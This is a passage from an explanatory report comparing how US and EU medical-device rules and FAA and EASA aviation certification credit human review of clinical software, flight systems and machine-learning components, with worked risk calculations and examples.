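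The rewrite would put N12's ideas into law. Bristows' *A forensic dissection of revised Classification Rule 11* explains that the new rule would follow the international framework more closely and apply to software that provides a "clinical benefit" for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. The rule would no longer have separate parts for decisions and monitoring.

Lawyers disagree about how the EU's draft revision would affect software classification. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision* expects that significantly more software could end up in class I, where most manufacturers don't need a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and expects almost all medical device software to stay in class IIa or above. This disagreement suggests the draft's wording is not yet clear enough to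 apply.

The industry association COCIR similarly objects, in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, that "inform" and "drive" are too open to interpretation. It wants to replace that distinction with oversight by a healthcare professional, which it considers a more reliable legal test. Manufacturers would then receive explicit credit for the human check, instead of obtaining it indirectly through the tier they claim, as they do now.

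### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies alongside the device rules and requires a human check. A medical device that is an AI system, or uses one as a safety component, is "high-risk" under the Act if the device rules require a notified body to assess it. Under the current Rule 11, this covers nearly all AI software that advises on diagnosis or treatment.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Providers can build them into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out. To the extent appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

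- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely.

The Act also requires the hospital, as the "deployer", to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, these duties cover noticing, deciding and acting, the three steps of a human check.

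A manufacturer that adds a clear display and an override button to a high-risk system has met the requirement in Article 14, but the system is still high-risk and must meet the other requirements, including those on risk management, data quality and accuracy. A product also remains high-risk if giving the clinician a larger role moves it from class III to class IIa, because both classes require assessment by a notified body.

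These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

Medical Device Network reports that the Commission's separate proposal on device rules would take medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk scope. Even without that change, software that a new Rule 11 moved into class I would normally no longer need a notified body's review or count as high-risk. A lower device class could therefore also remove the duty to make human oversight workable.

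### An intensive-care predictor in both systems

An imaginary company sells two programs for intensive care. The first reads each patient's heart rate and blood oxygen every hour and alerts the doctor if the patient seems likely to deteriorate within hours. The second uses age, diagnoses and a few laboratory results to estimate the patient's chance of dying in the year after leaving intensive care, so that doctors can plan follow-up. A doctor reads the output of both programs, and both come with a clear account of their data and testing.

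| | Deterioration alert | One-year estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Regulated as a device | Probably left alone under enforcement discretion |
| EU device class | IIb, or III if it diagnoses | Probably IIa |
| EU AI Act, if the program uses AI | High-risk | High-risk |

In the United States, the alert is a device for three reasons: its hourly readings form a pattern, its output is specific and the decision is time-critical. The FDA lists a nearly identical product among its examples of devices. Even if the company replaced the hourly readings with single laboratory results and disclosed everything about the algorithm, the alert would still be a device because the doctor has too little time to review it. The one-year estimate closely resembles the FDA's lung-transplant example. It also gives a specific output, but the company could probably sell it without FDA review if its inputs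 are well accepted for this purpose.

In Europe, both programs are devices. One of MDCG's examples is software that calculates a risk score from breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen to help reduce transfers to intensive care. MDCG counts it as a medical device but doesn't give its class. The alert would be in class IIb if it drives care in a critical situation, and in class III if the company claimed that it diagnoses a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company might prefer to claim that the alert only informs, which would put it in class IIa, but an alert is meant to bring someone to the bedside soon. The wording on vital signs also points to class IIb, and when several rules apply, the strictest prevails.

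The one-year estimate is harder to classify. If the patient's condition after intensive care counts as serious rather than critical, the program is in class IIa whether it informs or drives clinical management. A notified body would then have to examine evidence that the FDA would probably never ask to see.

The FDA's and MDCG's examples for cancer drugs differ in the same way. In the United States, a program that gives doctors a ranked list of approved chemotherapy drugs can be fully exempt from device rules if it shows the studies behind the ranking. MDCG puts a similar program in class IIa. Stroke software that reads brain scans gets no credit for a clinician's check in either system. It is a device in the United States and in class III in Europe.

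The two systems also differ on when a check deserves the most credit. MDCG's table lowers the risk class of software that only informs a decision, and the reduction is largest in critical situations. The FDA gives no exemption for decisions that are both critical and urgent, because clinicians are least able to check the output then. The categories don't match exactly, since a cancer can be critical without requiring a decision within the hour. But in an emergency, the FDA's approach is closer to what a safety barrier needs, because calling the output information doesn't give the clinician time to check it.

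### Is the ability to review enough?

Supporters of lighter rules argue that a doctor has training, a licence and facts about the patient that the software may lack, and that nobody has to follow the software's advice. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer, used this argument against the FDA's 2022 guidance, saying the agency must have a "very low view of healthcare professionals" if it thinks software can direct them (Epstein Becker Green, *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis*). Other critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote and so held back useful tools, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

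Strict rules can also harm patients. The Commission warns that excessive requirements may lead manufacturers, especially small ones, to delay or withdraw products. If a hospital goes without a program that would have prevented many prescribing errors, those errors will continue, and they won't appear in safety reports about the program.

The argument works best for software whose advice the user can verify from another source. For example, if a program warns of a dangerous interaction between two drugs, the doctor or pharmacist can check the warning against the official drug label. Such software mostly saves time, and regulating it like a diagnostic machine would achieve little.

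A risk score is harder for a doctor to check. The doctor may know that the model performed well on 50,000 earlier patients and still be unable to tell whether "37%" is right for the current one. Summaries of training data and test results help the doctor judge the product in general, but not catch an individual error. The FDA also asks manufacturers to show how the logic applied to the patient, which is more useful, but for a complex model this may be hard to explain in a form that a doctor can test. The 2026 policy on single outputs nevertheless covers several risk scores. Gonzalez and Newberger, who think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, and warn that scores without proper validation could endanger patients.

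The more basic objection is that clinicians who can review a recommendation may not do so. The American criterion concerns what the manufacturer intends the software to enable. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA describes a professional who "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the underlying studies or guidelines. It adds that developers may sometimes need usability tests to find out whether their design permits independent review. Neither the statute nor the guidance sets a share of recommendations that doctors must examine, or a maximum miss rate.

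The difference can be large. Suppose that doctors who examine the basis of a wrong recommendation catch the error 80% of the time, but that they examine only one recommendation in four and accept the rest. They then catch

0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, or 20% of the errors.

Their miss rate is 80%, compared with the 20% that a test with attentive doctors would have shown. These figures are invented, but the same product with the same labelling could produce either rate, depending on how many patients each doctor has to see. The FDA's rule on urgency only partly addresses this, because it concerns how soon the medical decision must be made. A decision about long-term treatment isn't time-critical, yet the doctor may have three minutes for it.

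Thompson's point about professional freedom doesn't answer this objection, because doctors who are free to reject bad advice can still fail to notice that it is bad. COCIR's proposed test has the same weakness if a manufacturer can satisfy it by stating that a professional oversees the software. Article 14 goes further by making the provider design for effective oversight and the hospital assign capable people to it, but it also doesn't say how many errors the overseer has to catch.

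## How does aircraft certification credit the flight crew?

Aviation regulators classify each way a system can fail, whereas medical regulators classify a product mostly by what its manufacturer says it is for. Aircraft manufacturers therefore have to work out what the pilots would face after each failure. In the United States, the central rule for large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations (14 CFR 25.1309), which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces. It requires failures with worse consequences to be rarer, and it applies to nearly everything on board, from the autopilot to the coffee maker.

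The rule's current wording comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024 and brought it closer to its European counterpart. Most of the guidance manufacturers need on crediting pilots is in a separate document, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also known as Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B. The circular is not binding, and a manufacturer can propose another way to comply.

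### How rare a failure must be

Manufacturers rate failure conditions, which are the effects of one or more failures or errors on the aircraft and the people in or near it. The rating depends on the phase of flight, the weather and outside events, so one faulty sensor can produce several failure conditions.

| Class | Aircraft and other people | Flight crew | Highest average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
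|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No extra workload | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Slightly more work, well within their capabilities | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress, possibly injuries | Significantly more work, or physical discomfort | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | So overloaded or distressed that nobody can rely on them to work accurately or completely | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B |
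| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | About 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) | A |

The rule requires major failure conditions to be "remote", hazardous ones "extremely remote" and catastrophic ones "extremely improbable". The numerical limits are guidelines from the circular. Manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability for minor conditions.

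In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft of one type that each fly 90,000 hours before retirement, a major failure condition exactly at its limit would occur about 900 times, or nearly once per aircraft. A hazardous one at its limit would occur nine times. The expected number for a catastrophic one is 0.09, so it would probably never happen. In addition, no single failure may result in a catastrophic failure condition.

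Probabilities suit parts that wear out, but not mistakes in software. The FAA's earlier advice, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), said that nobody could feasibly assess how many software errors remain after testing. For complex systems, manufacturers therefore rely on a disciplined development process, checking that the requirements are complete and that the design meets them. The rigour of this process depends on how severe a failure would be. Industry standards that the FAA recognises, such as ARP4754 for aircraft systems and DO-178 for software, grade the rigour from A to E, as shown in the last column of the table.

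These classes include effects on the crew, so they are broader than severity in the ISO standard for medical devices. A failure that injures nobody can still be hazardous if it leaves the pilots too busy to deal with whatever happens next. Classifying extra work as "significant" or "excessive" requires a judgement about people, and that judgement changes the permitted frequency by a factor of 100. Canada's regulator asked for definitions that also mention how hard a pilot must work to keep control. The FAA declined because the definitions already cover workload.

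The FAA's 1988 advice had no separate "hazardous" class. The FAA put both degrees of crew overload under "major", with a probability range from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹, and asked only that the more severe conditions be less probable.

### A functional hazard assessment, step by step

Manufacturers start a functional hazard assessment early in the design to find and rate failure conditions. One function they might assess is vertical landing guidance, which shows a pilot or an autopilot whether the aircraft is above or below the sloping path to the runway.

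1. The assessment team lists what the aircraft and its systems do, without analysing the detailed design.
2. The team works out how each function could fail. Landing guidance can disappear, be wrong with a warning, or be wrong while looking normal. The FAA gives a similar example of a system that predicts wind shear. Its software may be complex, but its failures come down to false alerts, misleading information and the loss of predictions.
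3. For each failure, the team describes the effects on the aircraft, the crew, the other occupants and people on the ground. These depend on the phase of flight. Wrong landing guidance hardly matters in cruise but can kill everyone on board near the ground.
4. The team looks for factors that would make the effects better or worse. Bad weather or smoke in the cockpit could make them worse. A second, unaffected instrument could reduce them, and so could a crew that recognises the problem and acts.
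5. The team assigns a class, which sets the probability limit and the development assurance level. The manufacturer coordinates with the regulator early on and updates the assessment as the design develops.

Assessors consider the flight crew in two steps. In step 3, they count the pilots among the people affected by the failure, so a heavier workload raises the severity. In step 4, they treat the pilots as a safety barrier, and the pilots' expected response lowers the severity. These roles can conflict, because a crew already struggling with one problem is less able to handle the next. The FAA notes that the number of failure conditions may influence how well the crew performs, and that several minor or major conditions can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

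Crediting the crew in step 4 can greatly relax the safety requirements. If the team first rates a failure condition as catastrophic, then concludes that pilots would notice it and recover with significant extra work, the condition becomes major. Its permitted frequency rises by a factor of 10,000, its development assurance level drops from A to C, and the rules now allow a single failure to cause it. The new rating depends on a prediction about pilots, which the team may make before anyone has flown the aircraft.

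### When the crew's action counts

In a circular, the FAA allows manufacturers to count crew action as an alleviating factor, but adds that crew action "should not be used in lieu of appropriate system design". The circular has no test for whether counting crew action is acceptable or is a substitute for good design, so manufacturers and regulators have to decide case by case.

A manufacturer that counts on the crew to correct a failure should make sure that pilots can detect it and are physically able to correct it in time. It should also consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. If the result would be severe, the failure may count as an "unsafe system operating condition", and the aircraft must then give the crew the information they need to act. The manufacturer can still keep a milder official rating if the alert and the expected response are good enough.

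The FAA strengthened this part of the rule in 2024. Boeing and the Brazilian and Canadian regulators asked it to specify that pilots must be able to act "in a timely manner", and it agreed. Canada's regulator also pointed out that the proposed text required the applicant to provide the information, which a manufacturer might do with a manual or a training course. The final rule instead requires the aircraft and its systems to provide it.

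An alert should come while the aircraft and crew can still prevent a catastrophe. The FAA wrote in 1988 that crew checks "have no value" if a catastrophic failure would occur suddenly and without warning. Losing an alert is itself a failure condition, and the FAA wants manufacturers to rate it as major unless they can justify another class.

Where the safety case needs a crew response, the manufacturer should verify three things:

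- the aircraft really gives the indication, whatever the cause of the failure and the phase of flight;
- the crew will recognise it;
- the crew can reasonably be expected to complete the necessary action successfully and in time.

These resemble the three steps of noticing, deciding and acting, although deciding gets less attention. A pilot may recognise an alarm and still misjudge its cause. Elsewhere in the circular, however, the FAA tells manufacturers to consider their assumptions about how well pilots "detect, diagnose, and respond". It expects manufacturers to consult pilots, engineers and human factors specialists, and says that complex situations may need simulator or flight tests.

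Under chapter 8 of the circular, manufacturers seeking credit for a crew action should consider what information the crew has, how complex the action is and how long pilots take to respond. The credit should agree with experience in service and with acceptable human factors evaluations. A manufacturer may then take credit for an action that doesn't jeopardise the crew's other safety tasks or require more skill or strength than the average pilot has. The flight manual should describe any action that the hazard rating relies on.

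Similar conditions apply to the crew's routine checks. Manufacturers may also assume that pilots will notice obvious failures during normal operation, even if they aren't looking for them.

If the crew can recognise the indications and the response doesn't overload them, the manufacturer may treat the corrective action as "satisfactorily accomplished", which in effect sets the crew's miss rate to zero. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to quantify crew errors, just as it found in 1988 that it couldn't count software errors. It requires more rigorous software development as the consequences get worse, but it has no comparable A-to-E scale for the evidence about the crew's response.

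A simple calculation shows how much this assumption can hide. Imagine a fault that occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and would be catastrophic without a correct response from the pilots. To keep catastrophes down to one in a billion flight hours, pilots could miss no more than 1 in 10,000 of these faults:

0.00001 × 0.0001 = 0.000000001.

The manufacturer doesn't have to demonstrate any such figure. A simulator study with a few dozen crews could show that an alarm is confusing, but it couldn't distinguish a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000, and the higher rate would make the catastrophe ten times as frequent.

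### How much time pilots get

For failures of the flight controls, the FAA does specify minimum times for the pilot's response. According to the FAA's *Control Systems—General* (2024), manufacturers should add up the time a pilot takes to recognise the failure, to react and to operate any disconnect system. They should normally allow at least one second for recognition. For the reaction, they should allow another second in manual flight or below 1,000 feet, and three seconds in automatic flight above that height. The reaction time is also three seconds if one pilot has to hand control to the other.

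Certification assumes that an unwanted autopilot movement in cruise continues for at least four seconds before the pilot responds, plus the time to disconnect the system. Below 1,000 feet, the minimum is two seconds. The shorter allowance makes sense if pilots are more alert close to the ground, but it also leaves the least time for surprise at the heights where it is most dangerous.

The 2024 circular emphasises evidence about pilots more than the 1988 one did. In 1988, the FAA allowed "full credit" for tasks it could realistically expect crews to perform correctly. The 2024 version drops that phrase and adds pilot response time, service experience and human factors evaluations to the considerations. In 2020, Congress had told the agency to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them.

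The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has raised the same issue in a proposed memorandum. FlightGlobal reported that the memorandum warned of a possible "disparity" between assumed and observed crew responses, a problem that the Boeing 737 MAX accidents had brought to attention. According to ifairworthy's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments*, the memorandum gives manufacturers a structured method for validating assumptions about crew responses in functional hazard assessments.

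A separate rule, 25.1302 in both the American and European codes, covers crew error. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* explains that Europe introduced it because manufacturers had little or no guidance on how to address pilots' limitations and errors. Industry is also working on methods for predicting crew error, and the General Aviation Manufacturers Association sent four regulators one such method in December 2024, in *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024). These methods can show designers where pilots are likely to make mistakes, which is useful even without a reliable error rate.

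### The same wrong guidance in three roles

Suppose a software error makes landing guidance show that the aircraft is on the correct path when it is too low. There is no warning, and the display looks normal. The ratings below are illustrative, since a real assessment would depend on the whole aircraft.

| Use of the guidance | What could reveal the error | Plausible class |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cue beside an independent main display | The main display disagrees | Minor |
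| Main reference for a pilot flying by hand in cloud | Height checks, a ground-proximity warning, then the sight of the runway | Hazardous, or catastrophic if none of these would work in time |
| Input to an autopilot that lands the aircraft in fog | Perhaps nothing until the last seconds | Catastrophic |

When the guidance is only an extra cue, an error in it causes some confusion and a little more work, but the pilots keep following the main display, so the aircraft stays on the right path. The credit belongs largely to the second instrument, and it is valid only if the two instruments are independent. If both displays take their data from the same faulty receiver, both will show the same error. The FAA lists sensors that feed several systems as a possible common cause of failure.

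When the guidance becomes the main reference, even a competent pilot who follows it flies too low. To notice the error, the pilot needs other evidence, such as a height that doesn't match the distance to the runway. In clear weather, the pilot would probably notice it by looking at the runway, and the condition might be rated only major. But the manufacturer can't lower the rating just because most landings are in good weather. The FAA says the analysis should usually assign a probability of 1 to encountering conditions the aircraft is designed for, such as flight in cloud.

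To rate a failure as hazardous, the manufacturer should also show that the aircraft and crew could still prevent a catastrophe. But the hazardous class includes failures that leave the crew too overloaded to be reliable. In those cases, the remaining protection has to come mostly from the aircraft, or from a task simple enough for an overloaded crew.

When the autopilot is flying, the pilots are free to watch the instruments, but they may see nothing outside and have very little time to respond. An airliner on approach typically descends at about 700 feet a minute, or nearly 12 feet a second. If the pilot responds after two seconds, the FAA's minimum for flight control failures, the aircraft sinks about 23 feet first. If the pilot needs five seconds to realise that normal-looking guidance is wrong, and one more to react, it sinks 70 feet. Close to the runway, the aircraft may have no more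 height than that. A catastrophic rating would require level A development and a design in which no single failure could produce the wrong guidance undetected.

In this example, the rating changes most between the first role and the second, even though in both the software only advises and a human flies the aircraft. The rating depends more on whether something independent would reveal the error in time than on who moves the controls, because a pilot who follows wrong advice flies the same wrong path as an autopilot would.

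The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) has since named these roles. It separates automation that presents information from automation that controls the aircraft, and sorts automated tasks into four categories. "Assistive" automation helps a pilot who performs the task, while "supervised" automation performs it under the pilot's watch. "Alternative" automation needs no supervision while it operates, although the pilot can still do the task. With "autonomous" automation, the pilot cannot do the task. The category is a significant factor in how reliable the system must be, but the framework has no table that converts categories into probability limits. In the framework, the FAA also concedes that traditional methods of assessing failures don't consider the range of pilot behaviour and performance.

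### Intended function and the tablet in the cockpit

Section 25.1301 of the regulations requires equipment to be of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function. A change in intended function can change the class of an error even when the software stays the same, as the landing example shows. A manufacturer might therefore be tempted to call a display "supplementary" to avoid costly development work.

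The rules for electronic flight bags limit this temptation. An electronic flight bag is a device, often a tablet, that replaces the charts, manuals and weather reports pilots used to carry on paper. Its applications don't need certification as part of the aircraft's design, but according to the FAA's *AC 120-76E* (2024), their failure must have no more than a minor effect, and they can't replace any installed equipment that the regulations require.

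According to a summary by ForeFlight, which makes a flight-planning app, the FAA divides applications into two types. Type A applications, such as a collection of regulations or noise procedures, have no safety effect if they fail. Type B applications have a minor effect if they fail, and may replace paper copies of required information.

Here the severity class restricts the intended function. A developer could not offer the landing guidance in the second row of the table as a flight bag application, because an error could do far more than minor harm. The developer would have to certify it as aircraft equipment or limit it to a role where errors hardly matter.

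The FAA backed up such a restriction in the 2017 version of its guidance, which let a tablet display the aircraft's own position only if an installed cockpit display also showed it, FLYING's *FAA Updates Commercial EFB Guidelines* reported. The pilot could then check the tablet against a certified instrument. The medical tiers have no such requirement. The FAA's safeguard is still limited, because a pilot may find the tablet easier to read and look at the installed display less often.

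### Air traffic control

Aircraft certification treats the pilot as a factor that alleviates or worsens a system's failure, whereas European law on air traffic management makes people part of the system itself. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, a "functional system" consists of the staff and the procedures they follow as well as the hardware and software they use. If a provider introduces a tool that suggests a new heading when two aircraft are on a collision course, the safety assessment must cover the controller who reads the suggestion and the procedure for checking it, as well as the software. If the provider later has one controller do the work of two, that changes the functional system and needs its own safety assessment, even if the software stays the same. The equipment can still have its own hazard ratings. FAA guidance on acquiring air traffic systems, for instance, includes functional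 hazard assessments and a procedure for setting development assurance levels. But the broader definition of the system makes it harder to keep claiming credit for a human check after the staffing or procedures behind it have changed.

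## How do Europe's rules for AI in aviation grade human authority?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has added a scale for how much people leave to machine learning, which is software that derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The scale runs from level 1A, where the AI only improves the information a person receives, to level 3B, where nobody supervises it. Ordinary aircraft certification has no such scale. Manufacturers rate what would happen if a machine failed, taking into account the pilot's likely response among other circumstances.

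EASA set out the scale in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It wrote the paper to show manufacturers what evidence it expects to ask for. The paper isn't law, but EASA can already refer to it when certifying a particular product.

### From 1A to 3B

EASA starts from the four stages of automation described by Parasuraman and colleagues: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It then considers how much authority the user keeps. Authority here means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

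| Level | What the AI does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | A tool predicts how fast an aircraft will climb, and an air traffic controller uses the forecast |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the user choose | Full | A system suggests a radio frequency, and the pilot accepts or changes it |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | A system continues an automatic landing, and the pilot can break it off |
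| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions itself under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot shares tasks with the pilot of a reduced crew |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts by itself | Limited, after an alert | One person oversees a fleet of drones and ends a drone's flight after an alarm |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts by itself | None | A delivery drone flies with nobody overseeing it |

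The examples for 1A and 3B are illustrations, and the others come from EASA.

A tool moves from 1A to 1B when it helps the user choose a course of action. Predicting another aircraft's path is 1A, while proposing turns to avoid it is 1B. The tool stays at 1B even if it shows only some of the options, or a single suggestion that the pilot can accept or amend. American medical guidance from 2022 was stricter about single suggestions because people may accept them without thinking.

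Levels 1B and 2A differ in whether the AI carries out the action. Level 2A includes systems that carry out a decision the pilot has made, such as an assistant that configures the aircraft for landing. EASA's text isn't entirely consistent. EASA says in one place that users implement all actions at Level 1, but in a later note it allows automatic actions at that level and calls them irrelevant to the classification. A manufacturer could therefore argue for either level in some cases, although EASA's rule is to assume the higher one when in doubt.

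At Level 2A, the user can cross-check every decision, and the division of tasks is fixed in advance. At Level 2B, the user and the AI can divide the work differently as the situation changes. In one of EASA's examples, the AI manages speed during a descent while the pilot controls attitude and trim but does not touch the throttles. The pilot can still intervene in every action but no longer approves every decision, so the human check often comes after the AI has started to act.

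At Level 2, the user can step in at any time. At Level 3A, the user overrides the AI only when safety requires it, after an alert. The human check therefore depends on the alert. If neither the AI nor a separate monitor detects an error, a person overseeing twenty drones has no reason to look at the one that is going wrong. Level 3B differs from 3A only in having no user involved, and EASA left the details for later guidance.

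Each product has one fixed level, based on the most it can do, even if the pilot uses it more cautiously for most of a flight. EASA classifies the main task that the user and the AI perform together. It advises against classifying each internal function, because a modest tool could then get a high level because of a calculation that nobody was supposed to supervise. Only systems that contain machine learning get a level, so a conventional autopilot has none, although it does far more by itself than an AI that suggests radio frequencies.

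A regulator can't tell from a user's full authority how many errors the user will catch. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) place their own tool at level 1A. The tool uses a language model to write possible accident scenarios for safety analysts, who review each one before it enters a hazard log. On average, 13% of the outputs from the version they selected were invalid, for example because they described a different outcome from the one requested. Analysts can discard invalid outputs, but they can't find hazards the tool missed by reviewing the scenarios it wrote. This is a good reason to keep using conventional methods alongside it, as the researchers intend.

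### Authority and criticality are separate inputs

EASA grades an AI system by its AI level and its criticality. Criticality is expressed as a development assurance level from A to E, which depends on how severe a failure would be. Together, the two gradings determine which of EASA's objectives a manufacturer has to meet.

Manufacturers always have to describe the application and assess its safety, security and ethical aspects, but the requirements for AI assurance, human factors and risk mitigation vary with the AI level. For instance, a 2B system needs ways to communicate with the user that a 2A system can largely do without. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, shows some ethics objectives starting at Level 1 and others only at Level 2. An AI that only advises can therefore have fewer objectives to meet, but its AI level does not make its failures less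 severe.

The following ratings are illustrative:

| AI system | AI level | Plausible severity of failure | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a radio frequency | 1B | Minor | D |
| Advises pilots how to avoid a collision | 1B | Hazardous or catastrophic | B or A |
| Adjusts cabin lighting, with an override for the crew | 2A | Minor at most | D or E |
| Lands the aircraft in fog, with an override for the pilot | 2A | Catastrophic | A |

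Even advice can be dangerous in collision avoidance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies simplified versions of ACAS X, a planned successor to the system that now warns airline pilots of other aircraft. ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or turn, and they judge whether they can do so safely before they act. A wrong instruction could still send them towards the other aircraft. The vertical version covers at most the last 40 seconds before the aircraft are closest, so the pilots have little time to work out that the advice is wrong.

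The pilot can still affect the severity rating, but only through the functional hazard assessment. EASA wants manufacturers to document who will use the system, what training they have, which tasks they perform and how they interact with the AI, and the assessment takes this description into account. As with a conventional system, a manufacturer can argue for a lower severity class if it can show that pilots would notice a failure and correct it in time, but labelling the product 1B doesn't show this.

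### Why EASA capped the assurance level

EASA also limited how critical an AI component could be. It would initially accept no components at assurance levels A or B that used supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. It would accept only level D for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples. Similar limits apply to the separate assurance scales for air traffic management. Issue 02 excludes any model that keeps learning in service, as well as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

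These caps apply at every AI level. In the table above, the collision adviser and the automatic landing system would both need an AI component above level C, so EASA would initially accept neither, even though the pilot has full authority over both. A manufacturer can't avoid the cap by promising that a human will check the output.

In conventional designs, manufacturers can sometimes develop a part to a lower assurance level than its function would require if an independent part would also have to fail before anything serious happened. EASA also ruled out this reduction for items inside an "AI/ML constituent", the unit that contains the model and the ordinary software directly around it.

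EASA attributes this restriction to limited experience with machine learning. Another good reason for caution is that two models can fail from a common cause, as when neural networks trained on similar pictures fail on the same foggy runway. In general, EASA asks manufacturers who rely on duplicate components to check that their errors are uncorrelated. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models whose errors were substantially correlated. Among the larger, more accurate models, this held even across different providers and designs. The study didn't test runway detectors, but it is a reason not to assume that a second model is an independent check.

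Tan also describes an alternative from earlier research, in which a simpler, more thoroughly verified component checks the AI's output while the AI runs. EASA's rules leave some room for such designs, since one system can contain parts with different assurance levels. The manufacturer would still have to show that this component works.

EASA set the cap on levels A and B because it had little operational experience with its new guidance, and because there was not yet an accepted way to show compliance with several demanding objectives at the highest levels. Engineers can trace conventional software back to written requirements, but no line of code in a trained model shows why it recognised a particular runway. They have to show instead that the model will perform well on data it was not trained on.

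One method that EASA suggests is to measure the model's error on known data and then add a margin for how much worse it might do on new data, called the generalisation gap:

error on new data ≤ error on known data + generalisation gap.

Suppose a runway detector is wrong on 3 in 10,000 known images, and its developers can show that its error rate on new images is at most 2 in 10,000 higher. They should then plan for 5 errors in 10,000 new images. But Christensen and colleagues note that for large neural networks, the limits that statistical theory can guarantee on this increase are usually too high to be useful.

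An average can also hide a dangerous weakness, as EASA acknowledges. If an invented detector fails on 4% of approaches to wet runways at dusk and never fails otherwise, and such approaches make up 1% of the total, its average error rate is

0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000.

The crew landing on a wet runway at dusk faces a rate a hundred times higher.

To find such gaps, EASA suggests dividing the operating conditions into small cells and checking that the data cover each cell. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls this a significant engineering hurdle when there are many conditions. Ten conditions, each divided into ten ranges, produce 10 billion cells.

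Christensen and colleagues avoided the problem for their simplified collision adviser. A very large table already held the correct advice for every point on a grid of situations. They trained neural networks to reproduce the table, checked every grid point, and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. For vertical advice, the networks were right on about 98% of the points. With the stored corrections, the system makes no errors on the grid and takes up about 223 megabytes, compared with at least 4 gigabytes for the original table.

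The approach requires a limited number of situations with known answers, so it wouldn't work for a camera that must recognise any runway in any weather. Even for collision avoidance, the guarantee covers only the grid points, and the system rounds real situations to the nearest one. The researchers argue that this design satisfies some of EASA's hardest objectives, which might eventually help support the case for higher assurance levels.

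EASA's cap roughly matches what others have achieved. According to Christensen and colleagues, earlier work showed that machine learning could fit conventional assurance processes up to level C in selected applications, such as reading runway signs. They consider standard verification methods insufficient above that level.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which cover Levels 1 and 2. The public had three months to comment, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's section on high-risk systems, which includes the duty of human oversight. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

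The proposal keeps a cap. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that it classifies AI systems by their authority, uses safety impact as an additional criterion, and is "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems". EASA also continues to rule out learning in service for safety-related systems. The statement doesn't mention assurance levels, so it doesn't confirm that the limit is still level C.

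A second proposal is meant to connect these general rules to the existing rules for each area of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The work is extensive, since EASA's plan for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists regulations on aircraft design, pilot licensing, air traffic control, drones and airports, among others. EASA's (2026) list of its recent AI publications for a September conference did not include the second proposal.

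On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the technical guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit facts and rules). EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. The September conference paper also includes a new Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information but does not interact directly with a user and is not linked to a decision.

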